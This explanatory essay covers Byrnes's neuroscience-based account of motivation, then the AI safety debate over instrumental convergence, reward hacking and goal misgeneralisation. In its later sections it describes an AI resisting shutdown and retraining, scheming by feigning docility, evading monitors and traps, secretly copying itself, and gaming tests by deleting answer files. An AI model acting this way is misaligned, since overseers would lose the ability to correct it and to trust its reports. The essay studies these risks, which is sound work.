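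A textbook value function estimates the sum of future rewards, but Byrnes suspects that the brain's version estimates something closer to the next definite outcome. If two rewards of 1 lie ahead and there is no discounting, the textbook value is 2, while the version he proposes would give 1. He argues from experience that a stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds does not seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for twenty. This is thin evidence. He also accepts that a sufficiently elaborate reward function could make either version behave like the other.

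Byrnes also applies the idea of an override to a story that the psychiatrist David Burns tells in *Feeling Great*. As a schoolboy, Burns was afraid of heights, and a teacher had him stand at the top of a twelve-foot ladder until the fear went away. After about 15 minutes of terror, the fear suddenly vanished and never came back. Byrnes suggests that the boy's assessors kept predicting danger until an innate circuit shut down the draining alarm, and that this override then retrained them. He admits this is highly speculative. Other accounts of exposure therapy would fit the story equally well.

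### Rats that had never needed salt

The most revealing evidence for separate predictions comes from *Instant transformation of learned repulsion into motivational "wanting"* (2013), an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge at the University of Michigan. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) uses it as the main test case. The rats had always had enough salt. In a test cage, a metal stick came out of the wall as a sound played. Eight seconds later the stick withdrew, and a device immediately sprayed water about as salty as the Dead Sea into the rat's mouth. The rats found this disgusting and learned to avoid the stick, and one pressed itself against the opposite wall.

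The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that together produce a severe lack of sodium and a strong appetite for salt. When the stick next appeared, the rats ran over, jumped on it and gnawed it. There was no spray this time, so they could not have learned by tasting it that the salt was now pleasant. Intense saltiness had always been unpleasant to them. The researchers also found raised levels of Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons, in several regions involved in motivation, including the nucleus accumbens and the area that contains many of the brain's dopamine neurons.

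This is hard to explain with a single stored value, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an assessor predicts salt with a strength of 0.9 whenever the stick appears. An innate rule values that prediction at −0.9 when the rat has enough sodium and at +0.9 when it does not. The rat's behaviour then reverses as soon as its need for sodium changes, without any relearning.

A learner that had stored only the value −0.9 for the stick would have to unlearn it. With a learning rate of 0.2, and salt now worth +0.9, the value would move to −0.54, −0.25, −0.02 and then 0.16, so the rat would need four mouthfuls before the stick attracted it. The real rats received none, and without any the stored value could only rise towards zero. Reversing every negative value when sodium runs low would not help either, because a signal for an electric shock might also have a value of −0.9, and the rat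 would start running towards shocks. The brain must therefore retain some information linking the stick to salt.

Robinson and Berridge measured the change in behaviour, from which Byrnes infers the salt assessor and the innate rule. In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (2014), Peter Dayan and Berridge give one alternative explanation for this kind of result, which they call model-based. They propose that the rat uses what it has learned to predict a particular outcome, the taste of salt, and then evaluates that outcome afresh based on its current bodily state. Byrnes objects that the label "model-based" covers two very different things, a model of the world that the cortex learns and a rule that the genome wires into the hypothalamus or brainstem.

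His objection has some force. A rat that had never lacked sodium could not have learned how good salt would be when it did, however well it planned. Dayan and Berridge's reading therefore also needs something innate to supply the new evaluation. The two readings differ on whether a rich model of the world or a small dedicated predictor carries the expectation of salt to that innate evaluation, and the experiment does not show which is right.

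Byrnes also raises the possibility that the rats were slightly short of sodium at some point while growing up and ate food that tasted faintly salty. Their overall value predictor could then have learned that salt is good when the body lacks it, and generalised from the faint taste to the much stronger one. He thinks this is less likely but worth testing.

### Why thirsty rats ignored the sugar water

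Another well-known experiment seems to point the other way. In studies that Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine reviewed in 2002, hungry rats learned that pressing a lever gave them sugar water and pulling a chain gave them food pellets. The experimenters later tested the rats when they were thirsty but not hungry, with neither the lever nor the chain delivering anything. Rats that had previously drunk the sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever. The rest pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, as if they did not realise that sugar water is especially good for a thirsty animal.

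Byrnes explains the contrast mainly by timing. The salt arrived the moment the stick withdrew, whereas a rat that wanted sugar water had to press the lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. He proposes that predictions of particular bodily signals fade quickly when an outcome is several seconds or steps away, while the overall prediction of valence extends to much more distant outcomes. When a rat considers pressing the lever, the innate circuits therefore receive almost no forecast of drinking, only the general value of the lever, which the rat learned while hungry.

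An accidental result in the same line of research supports him. Balleine reported in 1992 that rats trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but did not then open the flap. Rats trained while full pressed slowly when hungry but opened the flap often. Only the action closest to the food followed the rat's present needs at once. The smell of food near the flap could have caused this difference, but a 1995 experiment that examined timing more carefully still found that experience mattered more for distant outcomes than for immediate ones.

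A third experiment only appears to be a counterexample. In a 1983 study, Dickinson and a colleague trained two groups of rats in a cage with salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For one group, pressing a lever opened the door to the salt water, which the rats then had to walk to, and the other door opened by itself from time to time. For the other group, the arrangement was reversed. When the rats were later deprived of sodium, they immediately pressed the lever more, but both groups pressed it equally often, so they were not pressing it to get salt. Byrnes suggests that the cage itself made the rats expect salt, and that the resulting excitement made them more inclined to do whatever they thought of doing.

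Dickinson also experienced the effect himself. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon, drank too much wine and vomited. The next morning he set out to find more watermelon and began to feel sick only when he got close to the stalls. Byrnes sees this as another case where the general value of a plan extends further than a specific bodily prediction. In January 2026 he conceded that he had oversimplified, because a person who has gagged on the fruit may feel queasy just thinking about it. Some bodily predictions in humans must therefore extend further than his account had allowed.

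The timing explanation fits these results well, but Byrnes worked it out after they were published. He says such studies are hard to interpret even for someone who accepts his framework, because a change in behaviour can come from either the general value predictor or an innate response to a specific prediction.

### Does the brain have more than one teaching signal?

Each assessor needs its own correction signal, because a shared signal would train the salivation predictor in the same way as the predictor for tears. Byrnes thinks that most assessors are in the striatum and related tissue, including part of the amygdala, and that dopamine neurons carry many of the corrections.

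The fruit fly has the clearest example of this arrangement. The neurons that represent smells in its mushroom body have largely random inputs, so a given smell activates a different set in each fly. But the fly's genome reliably divides the mushroom body into compartments, each with its own output neurons. Marblestone mentions roughly 20 kinds of dopamine neuron in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, and these send signals to different compartments. When a smell accompanies an electric shock, certain dopamine neurons alter the connections from whichever smell neurons are active, and the fly then avoids that smell. A fixed signal thus gains a learned trigger, although no gene specifies which neurons represent the smell. The mechanism differs in detail from the equation above, since the pairing often weakens connections. Byrnes notes that some output neurons receive inputs that may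 bypass the random stage, which could give them useful responses from birth. The evidence that mammals inherited a similar system from an ancestor shared with flies is much weaker.

In songbirds, dopamine can signal something much more specific than food or pain. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song and then practises until he can match it. Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, played a distorting sound over one syllable about half the times a bird sang it. Dopamine neurons that supply the song-learning part of the striatum became less active after a distorted syllable and more active when the expected distortion did not occur. The birds received no food or other outside reward for singing well.

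This is measured evidence that a dopamine signal can serve one narrow skill. But the finch judges itself against a song it has learned, so the standard cannot be entirely innate. The signal is also a score for how well the bird sang, whereas a thought assessor receives a correction that indicates the right prediction. The finding makes specialised teaching signals more plausible in general, but it does not show that the brain has hundreds of supervised predictors.

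Laughter poses the same problem as debt, because laughing is innate but the concept of a pun is learned. Byrnes proposes that a brainstem circuit triggers laughter and other signals of play when it receives some evidence of danger together with stronger evidence of safety in company. Tickling supplies both kinds of evidence directly, through touch. A joke would have to supply them through assessors, which use the listener's thoughts to predict slight alarm and then reassurance.

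Research on rats supports the brainstem part of this idea. In *Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns of the rat periaqueductal gray* (2023), Gloveli, Simonnet and colleagues recorded from a region in the midbrain while they tickled young rats and played with them. Neurons along the sides of the region responded strongly to both, and became less active when the rats were anxious. When the researchers used light to switch off that part of the region, the rats played less and responded less to tickling. Rats whose cortex has been removed also still play. This is good evidence that innate circuits below the cortex control play and the rat's equivalent of laughter. It is still a conjecture that jokes trigger such a circuit or, more importantly, that another person's happiness or approval triggers an innate reward.

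### What would count against the model

Researchers could test Byrnes's explanation of the salt experiment, his main example, by recording from the neurons that predict salt. If he is right, those neurons should respond to the stick the same way whether or not the rat lacks sodium, and the reversal should occur only in the innate circuits that receive their output. Neuroscientists have identified brainstem neurons in mice that drive the appetite for sodium. If animals still rushed to the stick after such neurons were silenced, his explanation would probably be wrong.

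Byrnes's anatomical claims can also be tested. He expects part of the amygdala to contain dozens of small groups of cells, each sending its output to a fixed destination and receiving its own corrections. One group might produce goosebumps in everybody, though the thoughts that activate it would vary from person to person. *Transcriptionally defined amygdala subpopulations play distinct roles in innate social behaviors* (Lischinsky, Yin and colleagues, 2023) found two groups of cells with different embryonic origins that respond in different situations and connect to different places. That fits his model, but the study covers only two groups and does not show what trains them. If all such groups turned out to receive the same correction, the model would fail in its present form. Byrnes has already stopped using one set of recordings as evidence for varied dopamine signals, after the neuroscientist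 Nathaniel Daw persuaded him that they had a different explanation.

The claim about timing allows a more direct test, because experimenters can change the delay. They could train rats with a half-minute gap between the stick and the salt, check that the rats had learned to avoid the stick, and then deprive them of sodium. Byrnes's account implies that the specific prediction of salt would be too weak after that delay to reverse their behaviour. If the rats rushed to the stick the first time it appeared after the deprivation, that would favour a planner that can look ahead to the taste of salt and evaluate it afresh.

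## Would a neocortex without instincts be safe?

If a brain's goals begin in the hypothalamus and brainstem, an engineer might hope to avoid dangerous goals by building only the cortex. Hawkins takes roughly this view. He and Byrnes divide the brain in much the same way, and both think the cortex has no goals of its own. But Hawkins concludes that intelligent machines will not turn against people, while Byrnes thinks human extinction is likely on the present course.

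### Hawkins's map

Hawkins gives his reasons in a chapter of *A Thousand Brains* on the existential risks of machine intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world, and compares the model to a map. People can use a map for good or ill, but a map has no goals of its own. He traces the urges that make people dangerous to evolution and the old brain. In *Jeff Hawkins*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview from soon after the book came out, he points out that even the hummingbird in his backyard cares about its offspring, so such concerns do not come from intelligence. He thinks a machine built on the principles of the cortex could be conscious and hold a conversation without caring whether someone destroyed it.

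Hawkins also makes an engineering argument. A computer's designer cannot foresee every program that people will run on it, but knows that no program will add a new register, a small store inside the processor. Hawkins says he understands the cortex's mechanism well enough to make similar predictions. He expects that an intelligent car would learn its owner's habits but would not grow tired of driving. He thinks people who fear otherwise imagine a machine with an animal's drives because they have not separated intelligence from the brain's other functions.

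Hawkins calls the cortex alone "inert" and says a useful machine would also need a physical or virtual body, goals suited to its job, and some built-in sense of danger. His car already has a safeguard of this kind, which overrides him and brakes when he is about to hit something. He expects intelligent machines to disobey people in the same way if their designers build them to. He worries a good deal about people misusing AI, and even more about anything that can copy itself, which he says nobody should ever build.

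In the book, Hawkins also considers a machine that pursues a harmful goal and resists being stopped. He thinks this would require two unlikely conditions. The machine would have to accept its first instruction and ignore all later ones, which no designer would want. It would also need control over most of the world's communications, production and transport, which society can prevent with the precautions it already takes against people, such as requiring more than one person to launch a nuclear missile.

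### Horns, elephants and orangutans

Zador and LeCun made a related argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019). They wrote that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. People associate intelligence with dominance because it helped our primate ancestors gain rank and reproduce. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, whereas the males fight over mates. Orangutans are also intelligent, and mostly live alone. Zador and LeCun suggested that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Since AI does not go through natural selection, they saw no reason for it to have a survival instinct, and they thought weapons and lost jobs deserved more concern.

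These comparisons support the claim that intelligence and a desire for power can exist without each other. However, they don't cover a machine that has no interest in power or survival for their own sake but finds both useful for achieving another goal.

### The coffee robot

Researchers call this possibility instrumental convergence. Some means, including staying switched on, gaining resources and keeping one's goals unchanged, are useful for many different goals. Byrnes credits the idea to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. It became the main subject of a public argument when LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange.

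Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who wrote the AI risk book *Human Compatible*, answered with a simple mathematical model. A robot receives reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby may switch it off before it finishes, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave the robot any hatred, ambition or fear of death.

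This result depends on how much the robot loses by pressing the button. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a probability q that the person will switch the robot off first. If the robot leaves the person alone, it can expect 1 − q. If it presses the button, it gets the coffee but loses c, which leaves 1 − c. Pressing the button is therefore better whenever q is greater than c. In Russell's model c is zero, so even a tiny risk of being switched off is enough to make the robot press it.

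Most of LeCun's and Zador's replies were reasons why c would be large. LeCun thought that only very foolish designers would leave safeguards out of a powerful machine's objective, just as nobody sells a car without brakes. If q is 0.01, a penalty of 10 for harming a person easily outweighs the gain. Zador said that attacking people would be risky, because they would fight back or build robots to protect themselves. He compared the plan to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but an unlikely answer to choose. He said a robot too powerful to fear retaliation would have other options, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he wanted to prevent. Zador had given good reasons to doubt that the robot would kill anyone, but it would still resist shutdown in the alternative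 he described.

A penalty also covers only the acts it describes. In Byrnes's version of the story, the owner walks over to ask for tea instead of coffee. The robot foresees that this instruction would end the errand, so it turns off its microphone. A penalty for harming people does not apply, and c is again close to zero. The designers could add a penalty for turning off the microphone, but the robot could then leave the room. They need a rule against avoiding instructions by any means, and the robot would have to recognise such avoidance in situations they had not imagined. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher in the exchange, agreed with LeCun that nobody would want to build the robot without such priorities, but she described giving machines human values as an unsolved research problem.

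LeCun also noted that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of a single errand, but not of an open-ended job such as keeping a company profitable. He argued too that drives which merely serve other goals are much weaker than built-in ones. If they weren't, he said, orangutans would try to dominate one another. This may be true of apes, but it does not apply to a planner like Russell's, which values staying on exactly as much as the coffee it could not otherwise deliver. LeCun also proposed building specialised machines to defeat any that went wrong. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who was trying to mediate, took Russell's worry to be that these machines would carry weapons and might have the wrong objectives too.

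LeCun's best argument was that designers do not have to get an objective right the first time. Nobody can predict all the effects of a set of incentives, so people must be able to revise it, as governments revise laws. He said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later dropped time spent in the app as a measure. Russell took the same history as evidence that capable engineers had given a powerful system the wrong objective. Both readings are fair, but Facebook's engineers were correcting software that made no plans to stop them. If a machine could foresee the correction and prevent it, LeCun's remedy would fail when people most needed it. By the end, LeCun thought they might disagree only about how likely anyone was to build such a machine by accident. Bengio suggested that he and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem,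 while Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

### What the coffee argument assumes

In 2020, Hawkins said at a recorded research meeting of his company, Numenta, that he found it hard to believe a machine would ignore a request to stop. He said he might pursue something aggressively himself, but would agree not to if someone asked.

Byrnes replied on the company's forum that a robot would follow a new objective once its programmers had installed it, but until then it would judge the planned change by its existing objective. A novelist halfway through her masterpiece does not want to die before finishing it, and she would object just as strongly to brain surgery that removed her desire to write.

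Yet Byrnes also thought it too strong to claim that a machine with an objective will always find a way to stop people from interfering, which is how Hawkins understood Russell's argument. The machine would have to plan some distance ahead, be aware of itself and its surroundings, and reason across different subjects to connect an off switch with getting coffee. Its objective would also have to be the wrong kind, because a machine that wanted to do whatever its overseer wished would plausibly leave the switch alone. It also follows from the arithmetic that resistance must have a good enough chance of working to outweigh its downsides.

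Each assumption suggests a way to avoid the problem, such as making machines that plan only a short way ahead or know nothing about themselves. Byrnes considered these approaches promising, but said nobody had worked out exactly what to specify or how to build it. The approaches also conflict with the aim of building AGI. A machine that could found a company and run it for years would need foresight and broad knowledge, and would probably have to understand its own place in the business. For such a machine, the argument depends mostly on its goals and whether it could succeed.

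Nobody in the 2019 exchange estimated how often a plausible objective would lead to such behaviour. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that the participants should have been debating the probability that seeking power is the best policy, or that a machine would learn to seek it. Russell's model proves that an innocent goal can be enough to produce this behaviour, but not that most goals are, or that training would produce a machine that follows its goal so consistently.

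A member of the Numenta forum objected that a real AGI would have many temporary goals, not a single obsession. Byrnes answered that these could all be steps towards one larger goal, as when a person set on building intelligent machines has to learn about venture capital and management. He added that the argument does not need an obsession, since people have many conflicting goals and still make long-term plans for the ones they hold strongly.

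### Which drives would builders add?

Byrnes's main objection to Hawkins in *Two subsystems* is that "a cortex by itself was never the plan". Hawkins wants robots to prepare Mars for human settlers, and he remarks that nobody would send them there to lie around in the sunlight. He also gives an example of how motivation might work, in which the cortex suggests a route to food that passes some tigers and the old brain rejects it in response to the word "tiger". Byrnes largely accepts this picture, but he asks what would replace the old brain in a robot that is supposed to care about building a colony.

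Hawkins has not said how a robot building a Mars colony would get its goals. A programmer could not write a simple rule that recognises a Mars colony, let alone one that works out that the colony needs an oxygen machine, which needs a gear, which needs a lubricant. The robot would have to learn to value each of these, and what it learns to value might diverge from the rule used to train it. Byrnes finds an example in Hawkins's book, which describes people as trapped in bodies largely ruled by "an ignorant brute, the old brain" and discusses how the neocortex can thwart it. A neocortex without goals could not want to thwart anything. If a person's learned goals can conflict with the system that produced them, Hawkins has no obvious reason to rule out the same conflict in a machine.

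Byrnes sorts the drives that builders might install into three groups. One group may be necessary for the machine to become intelligent at all, and curiosity is the most likely example. A learner that knows nothing needs curiosity to make it explore, though its builders could probably remove that drive later. By then, a machine trying to invent a better solar cell would look for information because it had learned that information helps. A new learner might also need a drive to attend to human speech, which an ordinary sound classifier could provide. Builders will find and add these drives because their machines will not work without them.

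A second group contains all the other human drives, from hunger and awe to the social instincts behind guilt, loyalty and a sense of fairness. Byrnes thinks intelligence does not require them, since some capable people lack normal social feelings. Developers could therefore build a working AGI before anyone understands how these instincts operate.

The third group contains every other drive a programmer could invent, such as the drive to increase a bank balance. Byrnes expects builders to choose drives like this because they are easy to write and work well at first. A machine with few abilities earns money in the ways its owners intended, but once it can break into the bank's website, the same drive gives it a reason to do so. The drive to do whatever a supervisor asks also belongs in this group, because no animal has it. Byrnes thinks some invented drives could be very good for safety, but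 that nobody yet knows how to write one that would reliably keep an AGI under control.

The blog post *Nothing to worry about in AGI* quotes Hawkins as saying that engineers could put bad things into computers, just as they could make bad cars, "but we don't do that". This is a prediction about people as much as about machines. But a drive to earn money would not look bad to the company that installed it. LeCun's experience with Facebook gives some reason for optimism, because companies do change objectives that cause visible harm. Byrnes has to assume that early failures would be too mild or come too late to teach builders what they needed to know.

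Byrnes makes a similar criticism of Hawkins's safeguards. Automatic brakes work partly because the car is not trying to defeat them. He thinks programmers should add a module that stops an AGI from copying its own code, since it would help while the machine was still learning the basics. But if the machine came to want copies of itself, it would look for a way around the module. Because the module would be far less intelligent than the machine, the safeguard would last only if the machine wanted it to work. Someone at the Numenta meeting suggested having the machine propose each action and wait for approval. Byrnes liked the idea but did not know how to write code that would guarantee honest and complete proposals.

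### A machine that only answers questions

Builders could also leave out the goals and use the cortex only as an adviser. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Hawkins describes a learning system that people would tell what to learn and then ask questions. Such a machine would have no goal to protect, so the coffee argument would not apply to it directly. A reader of Byrnes's review of the book asked whether this would be the perfect tool. Byrnes replied that the idea had captivated him for a month or two a couple of years earlier, but he had come to doubt both its safety and its usefulness.

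Byrnes doubted that a neocortex without instincts would be useful, because some predictions make themselves true. If someone predicts rain and the sky stays clear, they can use the error to correct the forecast. But if a brain connected to an arm firmly predicts that the arm will move, the arm moves. A prediction that it would stay still would have been just as accurate, so accuracy gives no basis for choosing between the two. Byrnes thought the same was true of choosing what to think about. People learn from reward when to break a problem into parts and when to give up on a dead end. He thought a pure predictor could give answers that come to mind at once, but doubted that it could learn to work through hard problems, including how to make AI safe. He was not certain of this and did not want to discourage others from trying.

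Hawkins's own theory creates another difficulty. He holds that the cortex learns through movement, as when a finger explores a cup or a person walks through a new house, and he counts a program following links on the internet as moving too. In a 2025 interview on The Jim Rutt Show, *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, he says that every column of the cortex has a motor output, even in the areas that first receive signals from the eyes. Unlike a map, a learner of this kind needs something to choose its movements. Designers could keep that choice harmless by letting the machine explore a fixed library at random, then stopping its learning before anyone asked it questions. This would remove much of the danger, but it would also remove the continuous learning that Hawkins considers essential to intelligence.

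He founded the non-profit Thousand Brains Project to turn his theory into usable software. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes a platform for robotics as well as AI, so his current work is not heading towards a passive adviser. In a December 2025 talk, Thousand Brains Project's *2025/12* (2025), he set out his goals for 2026, which were to expand the community, build the platform and add capabilities. Motivation and safety do not appear in any of the talk's chapter headings. Byrnes's question applies even if the software is not dangerous, because anyone who uses it to control a robot will have to decide what the robot should try to do.

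Even if a prediction-only machine were safe and capable, Byrnes doubted that people would be satisfied with it, because they want robots that do the work. He thought the world would agree to stop at such machines only if someone had conclusive proof that machines with goals would cause a catastrophe.

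## Why not simply reward good behaviour?

A robot that does useful work needs goals, but trying to supply them by awarding points for good behaviour and deducting points for bad behaviour can fail in two ways. The rule for awarding points may have a loophole that lets unwanted behaviour score well, which researchers call specification gaming. Even if the rule is right, the robot may learn the wrong goal from it, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Both problems have occurred in simple programs, and they need different remedies.

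### A winning move that crashed the opponents

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1997 tournament in a graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin, in which programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One entry came from artificial evolution, which copies successful candidates with small random changes and discards the rest. The program encoded its moves in a way that allowed enormous coordinates, so it could play on a square extremely far away. Versions that opened with such a move won many games because the opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

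The same collection includes a system that repaired faulty software. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. The system produced a program that always returned an empty list, which cannot be out of order. In another experiment with this system, a candidate program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and every candidate then got full marks. Closing one loophole may expose another. Some physicists looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon got one with all the atoms at a single point. They corrected their model, got a result that broke a different physical law, and ended the collaboration.

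Lehman and colleagues chose these stories because they were surprising, so they don't show how often such failures occur. The programs came from evolutionary search rather than reinforcement learning, but both methods favour whatever scores well, and each failure came from a loophole in the scoring.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The program still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

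This reward had no loophole, since the program earned it only by getting the coin. Unlike the tic-tac-toe program, which scored well by means nobody intended, the CoinRun program scored badly because it was pursuing something other than the coin. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same points throughout training, and going right was probably easier to learn.

A success rate can hide this kind of failure, because a character that runs to the right will often bump into the coin. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a program with the standard training got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the altered levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline program. The trained program may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

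More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a program trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But the researchers knew which two goals the training had confused, while the designers of an AGI would have to guess which goals their training might confuse.

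A machine can also come to pursue a means as if it were the goal. Langosco and colleagues rewarded another program for opening chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Each chest used up one key. When they reversed the proportions, the program went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. A machine running a business that was always short of money during training might likewise learn to hoard it.

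### Why penalties can teach concealment

Designers might try to close the loopholes by having a supervisor punish cheating. Byrnes calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on a system's outward behaviour and its results. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that almost every reward in the research literature is behaviourist, and that all such rewards share a weakness. A supervisor can punish only the lies she notices, so in practice she penalises the system for getting caught rather than for lying.

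Suppose a machine writes a company's monthly reports, and it gains 10 points whenever it leaves out an embarrassing loss. If the supervisor finds out, it loses 100 points. An honest report scores zero. If p is the chance of being caught, then:

average score from cheating = 10 − 100p

Cheating therefore increases the machine's average reward whenever the supervisor catches fewer than 10 per cent of omissions. If the supervisor catches 20 per cent, cheating lowers the reward by an average of 10 points, and honesty seems the better policy.

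But some omissions are easier to spot than others. Say half are clumsy, with a 39 per cent chance of discovery, and half are careful, with a 1 per cent chance. The clumsy ones score −29 on average and the careful ones +9, which still gives an overall average of −10. A learner that can tell the two apart will score highest by giving up only the clumsy ones. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points lowers the break-even chance of discovery to 1 per cent, but any omission less likely to be discovered than that still gains points on average.

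Something similar happened to Charles Ofria, a contributor to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, with programs that had no understanding. He was studying digital organisms that copied themselves, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and eliminated the fast ones. Organisms evolved that recognised the test's inputs and stopped copying themselves there. After he matched those inputs to the normal ones, organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test. He succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors. Punishing what a test detects can therefore favour evasion, though better monitoring can defeat it, at least when the organisms cannot plan around the monitoring.

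Byrnes expects much worse from an AGI. He thinks it would learn that breaking rules undetected is good in general, and would secretly copy itself onto the internet if it were sure of getting away with it. The copy could gather money and power and help the original with almost any goal. The AGI would pretend to be docile until it had such a chance, and Byrnes calls this scheming. He admits that the argument is not conclusive, because learners do not find every strategy that would score well. Earlier that year, in the longer *Self-dialogue* (Byrnes, 2025), he wrote that he had long felt confused about the question.

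Designers could set traps, offering the machine fake chances to misbehave and punishing it when it took them. Byrnes thinks this would only teach it to recognise traps. He compares the machine to a prisoner whom guards catch and punish for several escape attempts. If a riot later leaves the guards dead and the gate open, the prisoner will leave. The comparison is biased towards Byrnes's conclusion, because the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, whereas training would create the machine's desires. The comparison holds only if the machine has already benefited from cheating that nobody noticed.

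A commenter on the post objected that monitors do not have to be perfect, only good enough that the machine cannot exploit them systematically. In the example of the reports, they would have to keep p above 10 per cent for every kind of cheating the machine could find. Byrnes accepts that AI assistants might hold a machine back, but he thinks a few undetected successes would be enough to make it want to cheat. He compares it to a small child who enjoys being at the top of a climbing frame and says he would like to go to outer space. It is easy to stop the child from going but very hard to stop him from wanting to.

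The reader also argued that rewards depend on what a machine did over a limited period, so it should learn to like only schemes that bring reward within that period. Byrnes replied that people plan much further ahead than any period over which they have been rewarded, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a thirty-year career plan.

The arithmetic shows that undetected cheating earns more reward, and it is reasonable to expect a capable learner to discover this. The further claim that a machine that doctors a report would come to want worldwide power rests on analogies with children and prisoners, who have human drives that a machine may lack.

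### Could a learned judge do better?

A designer who cannot write a rule for good behaviour could collect examples of good and bad behaviour and train a second program to tell them apart. That program's output would then be the reward. Developers of language models already use programs of this kind, called reward models.

The judge will make mistakes, and a strong optimiser will find them. Suppose ordinary plans are worth between 0 and 10 points, and the judge scores them to within a point. One plan in a million is so strange that the judge gives it 50 although it is worthless. A learner that considers a hundred plans has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding such a plan, so the judge is adequate for it. A learner that considers ten million will find about ten and prefer them to every good plan, which makes the same judge useless. Image classifiers have a similar weakness, because the pictures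 they score highest as examples of an object are often bizarre patterns that no person would recognise.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed model in place of human raters, trained a second model to imitate its judgements, and then trained a language model to score well with the imitation. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the score from the original judge rose at first and then declined as the language model moved further from its starting behaviour, while the score from the imitation kept rising. Gao and colleagues could predict the peak in the original judge's score for imitations of different sizes, so engineers might learn when to stop training. But the researchers could use the original judge to detect the decline, and the designers of an AGI would have no such check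 on what people really value.

Another remedy is to penalise plans that are unlike anything the judge has seen. Byrnes thinks this would also rule out new ideas, which are the reason for building an AGI. A commenter on his post proposed a subtler version, in which the judge estimates its uncertainty about each plan and subtracts, say, five times that amount from the plan's score. A strange plan that scores 50 with an uncertainty of 12 would drop to −10, below a familiar plan that scores 8 with an uncertainty of 1 and drops to 3. The machine would then have a reason to investigate the strange plan safely. If a small trial confirmed the score and cut the uncertainty to 2, the plan would rise to 40. This answers Byrnes's objection about new ideas, provided that the judge's uncertainty estimates are reliable. If the judge gave a bad plan a high score with low uncertainty, it would still approve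 it.

### Understanding what the designer meant

An intelligent machine would presumably know that its designers wanted honest reports. Byrnes disagrees with people who expect this knowledge to solve the problem, arguing that observation improves a machine's world model but only reward adjusts its value function. A person who learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gains a new belief but no new desire. Learning what its designers intended would not make the machine want it, either.

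People are in a similar position with evolution. As Langosco and colleagues note, evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, but people tend to care more about things like food and love. Learning this does not make a biology student want as many children as possible.

Understanding what its supervisor expects could make a machine behave worse, because it can better predict which omissions she will notice. That understanding would help only if the machine already wanted to do what its designers meant, and getting it to want that is the original problem.

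### The dilemma of reshaping desires

If reward keeps adjusting what a machine wants, its desires will fit the reward more and more closely, including the mistakes in it. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) considers the obvious fix of switching off this adjustment at some point while the machine goes on learning about the world. The risk is that the machine then keeps whatever goal it has. A CoinRun program frozen after its original training would keep running to the right forever, however many displaced coins it passed. Byrnes therefore attributes specification gaming to updates that make desires worse, and goal misgeneralisation to a lack of updates that would correct them.

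Stopping training early may not keep the machine from learning loopholes. Engineers often stop early so that a program learns the main pattern in its data and not the noise. That would work here if the machine learned the intended goal before the loopholes, but Byrnes doubts that it would. "Don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people" both require the machine to model what others believe. Getting caught has the more immediate consequence, since people become annoyed, so the machine might learn the second rule first.

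Instrumental convergence also gives the machine a reason to prevent the updates. It could alter its own code or avoid experiences that might change its goals, just as Byrnes has never smoked because he does not want to become addicted. This would be good if its goals were already good, but it would protect bad goals just as well.

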